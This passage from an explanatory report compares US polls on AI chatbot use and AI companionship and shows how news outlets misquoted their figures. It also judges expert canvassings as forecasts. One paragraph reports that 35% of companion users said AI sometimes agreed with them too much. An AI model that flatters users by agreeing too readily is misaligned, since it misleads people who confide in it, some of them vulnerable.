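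The detailed results cover only the 1,000 companion users. Of these, 31% considered their AI a friend, 53% didn't, and 15% said it was more complicated than that. Since 27% of online adults qualified as companion users, about 8% of online adults both qualified and called AI a friend. The 39% of companion users who agreed that AI "understands me better than most people" are about 11% of online adults. YouGov didn't ask the other 3,031 people it screened these questions. A few of them might have said yes, but they had reported either little AI use or none of the seven purposes.

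When asked whom they would rather have a conversation with, 59% of companion users chose friends or family, 11% chose AI and 27% valued both similarly. But 39% had told AI things they wouldn't tell other people, and in written answers several described confiding suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. Others rejected the idea of AI as a companion, and one called it "just another tool". Some 35% said that AI at times agreed with them too much, and 15% said that it made them feel less in touch with reality.

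### How other polls compare

Polls by other organizations give quite different figures for AI use. For *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), Pew Research Center asked people in February 2026 whether they ever use chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. The share who do was 49%, according to KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), a radio station's copy of an ABC News story. In March, Ipsos (2026), polling for the research group Epoch AI, showed 2,021 adults a list of AI services and asked which they had used in the past week. The most common answer was ChatGPT, at 31%.

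In June 2025, the Census Bureau asked adults the broader question of whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 57% said yes. That figure can include adults who have never used AI themselves but live with someone who has.

SSRS also runs its own regular survey of AI use. Its *AI Usage in America* (2026) reports that 65% of adults in May 2026 had used AI in the past week, the same as the center's figure. *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026), from the marketing news site PPC Land, reports that 48% in February had used no AI platform in the past week, so about 52% had.

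| Poll | Date | What the figure counts | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Jan. 2025 | People who ever use LLMs | 52% |
| Census Bureau, from USAFacts | June 2025 | People with any AI use in their household in two months | 57% |
| Pew Research Center | Feb. 2026 | People who ever use AI chatbots | 49% |
| SSRS, from PPC Land | Feb. 2026 | People who used an AI platform in the past week | 52% |
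| Ipsos | March 2026 | People who used ChatGPT in the past week | 31% |
| SSRS | May 2026 | People who used an AI platform in the past week | 65% |
| Rainie and Anderson | May 2026 | People who used an LLM in the past week | 65% |

The time period in a survey question can affect how many people count as AI users. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of adults said they had ever used ChatGPT. In an Ipsos survey about two weeks later, 31% said they had used it in the past week. The figures for Gemini were closer, at 24% and 21%.

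SSRS found more weekly users in February than Pew found users of any kind. The time period can't explain this, because everyone who used a chatbot last week should also say that they ever use one, so the weekly figure should be lower. Going by the ChatGPT figures, about 70% of people who ever use a chatbot use it in a given week. If the same share applied to Pew's 49%, about 35% would be weekly users, some 17 points below SSRS's figure. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from two different samples and one product. One possible reason for the gap is that people are more likely to remember using a service when they see its name. Someone who reads the AI answers on Google's search page might also tick "Gemini" but not think of themselves as a chatbot user. The samples may differ too, and only a poll that asked the same people both questions could separate these effects.

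Timing may explain much of the 16-point gap between Pew's 49% in February and the center's 65% in May. SSRS's weekly figure rose 13 points over those three months. Part of that rise may come from SSRS adding Meta AI to its list of services in March, since people who used only Meta AI would not have counted as users before then. But other evidence also points to rapid growth. Edelman (2026) reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August.

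The matching 65% figures from SSRS and the center may not be independent evidence. Both surveys reported on the same seven chatbots and separated personal from business use. Their results for individual chatbots are also close, with Claude at 9% in both and Copilot at 17% and 19%. SSRS ran the center's 2025 polls, so the two surveys may have shared a questionnaire or even respondents.

Estimates of daily use vary even more. Pew found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily in February 2026, three times Edelman's 8% for use on at least six days a week in March. People who call themselves daily users may well report fewer days when they have to count them. The center's 17% for daily use in January 2025 comes from a question about general habits, like Pew's, so it is better compared with Pew's figure than with Edelman's.

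## How the results have been cited, and whether they work as forecasts

### How the figures travel

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025) reported the January 2025 poll's "ever use" as "Half of Americans now use" LLMs. The Hill's *Majority of Americans have used AI models like ChatGPT* changed the verb again, to "have used", but it is one of the better news reports on the survey. It gives every answer from "almost constantly" to "not at all", with both sample sizes and both margins of error. Its one error is that it introduces these answers as parts of the 52%, when they are shares of all adults. "Majority" is also a little strong for 52% with a margin of error of ±3.2 points.

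Sanchez (2026) also covered the center in *Survey*, a news brief for Inside Higher Ed. The brief correctly gives 65% as the share of adults who had used a chatbot in the previous week, but then describes the same people as "regularly using" LLMs. It also says Americans are "increasingly concerned" about AI's effect on human connection and thinking, which a single poll can't show. It highlights the finding that people expected better guidance on adapting to AI from technology companies, colleges and employers than from governments or houses of worship.

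The Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, a policy body, published a digest of the Imagining the Digital Future Center's 2025 canvassing. The first sentence refers to "a majority of global technology experts", and the second explains that the answers came from "a select group of experts". Anyone who reads only the first sentence will be misled, because some 300 self-selected respondents can't show what most technology experts worldwide think.

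Academic organizations have mostly shared the reports without using their figures as evidence. The Social Science Research Council listed the companions survey by Rainie and Husser and correctly described its population as "internet-using U.S. adults". Clifford Lynch, director of the Coalition for Networked Information, announced the 2024 report to the coalition's readers. Lynch disclosed that he had contributed to it, and had also answered the previous canvassing with Pew. The center invites people who write and speak about technology, so some of the people best placed to publicize a canvassing will have taken part in it.

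### The Washington Post and the 27%

The *Washington Post*, whose staff had helped create the companions questionnaire, reported the results on September 2, 2026. Its story, which Newsday also carried, discloses that the researchers worked "in collaboration with The Washington Post". Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions*, a notice celebrating the coverage, doesn't mention the collaboration. Newspapers often help design polls, and the Post's role doesn't make the answers wrong, but it does mean that the story isn't independent evidence that the survey was newsworthy.

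The *Post* story gives the 27% as a share of "Americans" rather than of internet users, though it explains that the category includes entertainment. It also says the 1,000 companion users "regularly" used AI in these ways, when doing so once in six months was enough to qualify. The Center Square, a news service, made a larger mistake. It opened its story by stating that social isolation "will increase" as people use AI companions, but the poll had only asked companion users how likely they thought this was.

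Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with help from Claude, objects that the 27% covers much more than what people usually mean by companionship. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that only 1 in 10 adults used chatbots for emotional support, and Shimabukuro also cites Pew's figure of 4% for companionship. According to Shimabukuro, the Congressional Research Service, which briefs US lawmakers, cited Pew's numbers in August. That may only reflect timing, since the *Post* story came out in September.

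The two surveys agree fairly well on comparable items. About 9% of online adults are companion users who had discussed their feelings with AI, and about 5% are companion users who had used it for company when lonely, close to Pew's 10% and 4%. These narrower figures are better measures of emotional reliance on AI than the 27%, which covers the broader category.

### Two misquoted headlines

WPTV, a local television station, republished a story from the Scripps news group as *Half of Americans regularly use artificial intelligence tech like ChatGPT, survey says*. If "regularly" means at least several times a week, the figure in the headline should have been about a quarter.

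The story then says that 34% used LLMs at least once a day, 18% several times a week and 10% "almost constantly". These figures are about twice those in the topline because they are shares of LLM users. Dividing the topline's 17%, 10% and 5% by the 52% who used LLMs gives 33%, 19% and 10%, which matches apart from rounding. The story doesn't say that its figures cover only users, so a reader could easily conclude that a third of all adults used LLMs daily.

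Japan's National Diet Library's *米・イーロン大学、米国における大規模言語モデルの使用に関する調査結果を公開* has the same problem. It describes a survey of 500 people who had used an LLM and says that 52% used one "routinely" (日常的に). This misstates the survey's headline result, although it happens to be about right for users, because 27% of adults is 52% of LLM users.

The Decoder made a different error in its headline, *Nearly half of U.S. adults believe LLMs are smarter than they are*. The survey's 49% is a share of LLM users, which The Decoder reports correctly further down in the article. Since 52% of adults were users, about 25% of adults (0.49 × 0.52) both used LLMs and thought them smarter than themselves. SSRS didn't ask non-users the question. The headline would be true only if non-users rated the models about as highly as users did, and people who avoid a technology may well think less of it.

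Four questions would have caught nearly all of these errors:

1. Who answered: all adults, internet users, LLM users, companion users or invited experts?
2. What exactly did the question ask?
3. Which answers could people choose, and did these include "not sure" or a middle option?
4. When did people answer? The publication date can be months later.

A safe wording of The Decoder's figure would be "In January 2025, 49% of US adults who use LLMs thought the models were smarter than themselves, 18% thought they were about as smart, 20% thought they were less smart, and 14% didn't know."

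### What it takes to score a forecast

Even an accurately quoted expert answer may be useless as a forecast. To score one, you need a probability, a date and a test of what happened. A common method is the Brier score,

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. One result says little about a forecaster, but an average over many questions shows whether the probabilities were any good.

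The center's questions usually have a date but lack a clear test of the outcome and a numerical probability. Two people could look at the same evidence in 2035 and disagree about whether AI's effect on empathy had been "more negative than positive". In the AGI questions, one expert might choose "somewhat likely" to mean 55% and another to mean 80%.

The share of experts who expect something can be very different from its probability. If 100 experts each think an event has a 55% chance, all 100 may call it likely, and the reported share would be 100%. A split of 48% to 52% could come from people who are all close to undecided, or from two groups who are nearly certain of opposite answers.

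### Robots and jobs by 2025

*AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (Smith, Anderson and Rainie, 2014) reports one of the center's older canvassings, which asked whether AI applications and robotic devices would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025", a date that has now passed. Between November 2013 and January 2014, the center and Pew Research Center invited more than 12,000 experts and members of the interested public to take part, and 2,551 answered at least one of eight questions. Pew reported that, of the 1,896 who answered the question about jobs, 48% said yes and 52% said no.

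The result is hard to judge even now. The question didn't name a country, and no official statistic counts the jobs that AI and robots have destroyed or created. US unemployment stayed between 4% and 5% in 2025, so the mass joblessness that some respondents feared had not happened there. But AI and robots could still have displaced more jobs than they created, if the rest of the economy added enough jobs to offset the loss. The respondents also split so evenly that about half of them were going to be right whatever happened.

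The written answers are easier to check than the votes, and they separate predictions about technology from predictions about jobs, which a single yes-or-no vote does not. Christopher Wilkinson, a retired European Union official, expected most people to be "untouched by these technologies for the foreseeable future", but by January 2025 half of US adults used LLMs. Mike Roberts, the first president of the organization that manages internet domain names, thought that electronic avatars able to do substantial work were "years, not decades away". His prediction has held up far better. Roberts expected a net loss of jobs, and Wilkinson did not. Some of the pessimists were right about the technology, but the optimists' view of employment fits the 2025 figures at least as well as the pessimists'.

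Frick (2014), in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Experts have no idea if robots will steal your job*, took the split as a sign of ignorance. The article also gives the number of experts as 2,551, which is the total for all eight questions. Frick may be right, but many respondents argued their side with confidence, though John Markoff, a science writer at the *New York Times*, objected that the form had no option for "too hard to predict".

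In *A critical review of Pew's survey on automation and jobs* (2014), a post on the blog The Question Concerning Technology, Doug Hill calls Markoff's comment the smartest in the report and doubts that all the respondents had real expertise. His doubt is reasonable, because the center and Pew also sent the form to academic mailing lists and Pew's own subscribers, and 33% of respondents gave their main area of interest as "other". Hill searched the full report for "climate" and found nothing, so nearly two thousand people had apparently left out one of the largest influences on the future economy.

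### The record on 2014 and 2020

The first canvassing, in 2004, asked 1,286 experts what the internet would be like in 2014. In 2014, a telecommunications consultant judged many of the predictions wrong in *Predictions Ten Years Later*, a post on the blog POTs and PANs. For example, 66% had expected at least one devastating cyberattack, but the consultant thought none of the attacks since 2004 had been crippling. The consultant credited the 59% who had expected more surveillance by governments and businesses.

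Two of the 2004 results show that the share of experts who agree with a prediction is a poor guide to whether it will come true. Pew Research Center reported that 32% of the experts agreed that people would use the internet to filter out political views they disliked, while about half disagreed or disputed this. The experts split the same way on whether online voting would be secure and widespread by 2014. The doubters were right about voting, but the blogger thought they had been badly wrong about political filtering.

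The center and Pew published their own assessment in December 2020. Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) covers eight topics and includes two separate predictions for one of them.

| Prediction for 2020 | Experts' answer | Assessment in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The internet has enhanced human intelligence | 81% agreed | Complex, with evidence on both sides |
| The internet has made people much more tolerant | 56% disagreed | No explicit verdict, but warnings about polarization |
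| Technology firms must help protect citizens from their governments | 51% chose this | Did not happen, and neither did the alternative |
| English has displaced some other languages | 57% disagreed | Experts "somewhat accurate", with large caveats |
| Virtual reality makes most people more productive but causes serious addiction | 56% agreed | Not quite |
| Augmented reality and virtual worlds are part of most well-equipped users' lives | 55% agreed | Not yet |
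| Knowledge workers have willingly merged work and personal time, for the better | 56% agreed | "Indisputably true" |
| Anyone anywhere can get mobile service at extremely low cost | 56% agreed | Wide coverage, but large differences in price |
| Institutions are much more efficient and responsive | 72% agreed | Mixed |

*The predictions are shortened.*

On a generous reading, the majority was right about tolerance, languages and work, wrong about technology firms and both kinds of virtual experience, and neither clearly right nor wrong about the other three. Even the "indisputably true" verdict on work is too favorable. The prediction was that knowledge workers would willingly give up the boundary between work and home and be better off for it, but the assessment's main evidence is that the pandemic forced people to work from home.

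In Elon University's news release *Digital Life 2020* (2020), Rainie calls most of the experts' predictions "striking in their accuracy". The assessment doesn't support this, because it has no scoring rule and covers only 9 of the roughly 33 predictions about 2020 in the four canvassings. Anderson, who had studied thousands of predictions from the 1990s, similarly told VOA that many were "incredibly prescient", but in a collection that large some would look prescient by luck.

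### Other ways to ask experts

Pew Research Center (2025) chose experts more narrowly for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, released in April of that year. It looked for people living in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. This defines "expert" more clearly than the Elon center's mix of technologists, professors, futurists and activists, though it favors researchers over people who study AI's social effects. Pew also surveyed 5,410 members of its random panel of US adults and interviewed 30 of the experts in depth. Most of the experts' survey answers were categories such as "positive" or "negative", so they are no easier to score than those in the Elon center's surveys. Pew also warns that the experts' answers represent only those who responded.

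The Forecasting Research Institute asks for probabilities in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP tracks the views of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff from think tanks. It also includes 58 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 1,022 members of the public. Because LEAP is a standing panel, a change in its answers is less likely to come from a change in who was invited.

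In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. That forecast has a number, a date and a reasonably clear test, although people could argue over "substantially". Probabilities also let researchers separate experts' own uncertainty from their disagreements with each other. Across all the panel's questions, each accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. Elon's center can't make this calculation from answers like "somewhat likely".

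LEAP's results can also be misquoted. In November 2025, commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the institute had reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would say that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected its report.

The argument for canvassing experts is that it collects their reasons, including ones the organizers hadn't thought of. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* says the project began in 2001, when Rainie suggested recording expectations about the internet, modeled on a study of what people at the start of the 20th century had expected from the telephone. The Pew Internet & American Life Project's report on the 2004 canvassing included the same warning against generalizing as later reports. In a later canvassing, the organization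 asked experts to choose between paired opposing scenarios, largely to get them to write responses. The scenarios were "designed to provoke detailed elaborations".

The canvassings work well as a collection of arguments. Markoff's objection to the jobs question is on record because respondents had space to explain their answers. In the 2020 assessment, the futurist Jamais Cascio returned to an argument from a decade earlier and explained that it had left out the internet's effect on emotion. LEAP collects probabilities as well as reasons, and Murphy and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million words of explanation from its participants. The center could likewise keep its essays and ask for a few probabilities on questions with clear tests.
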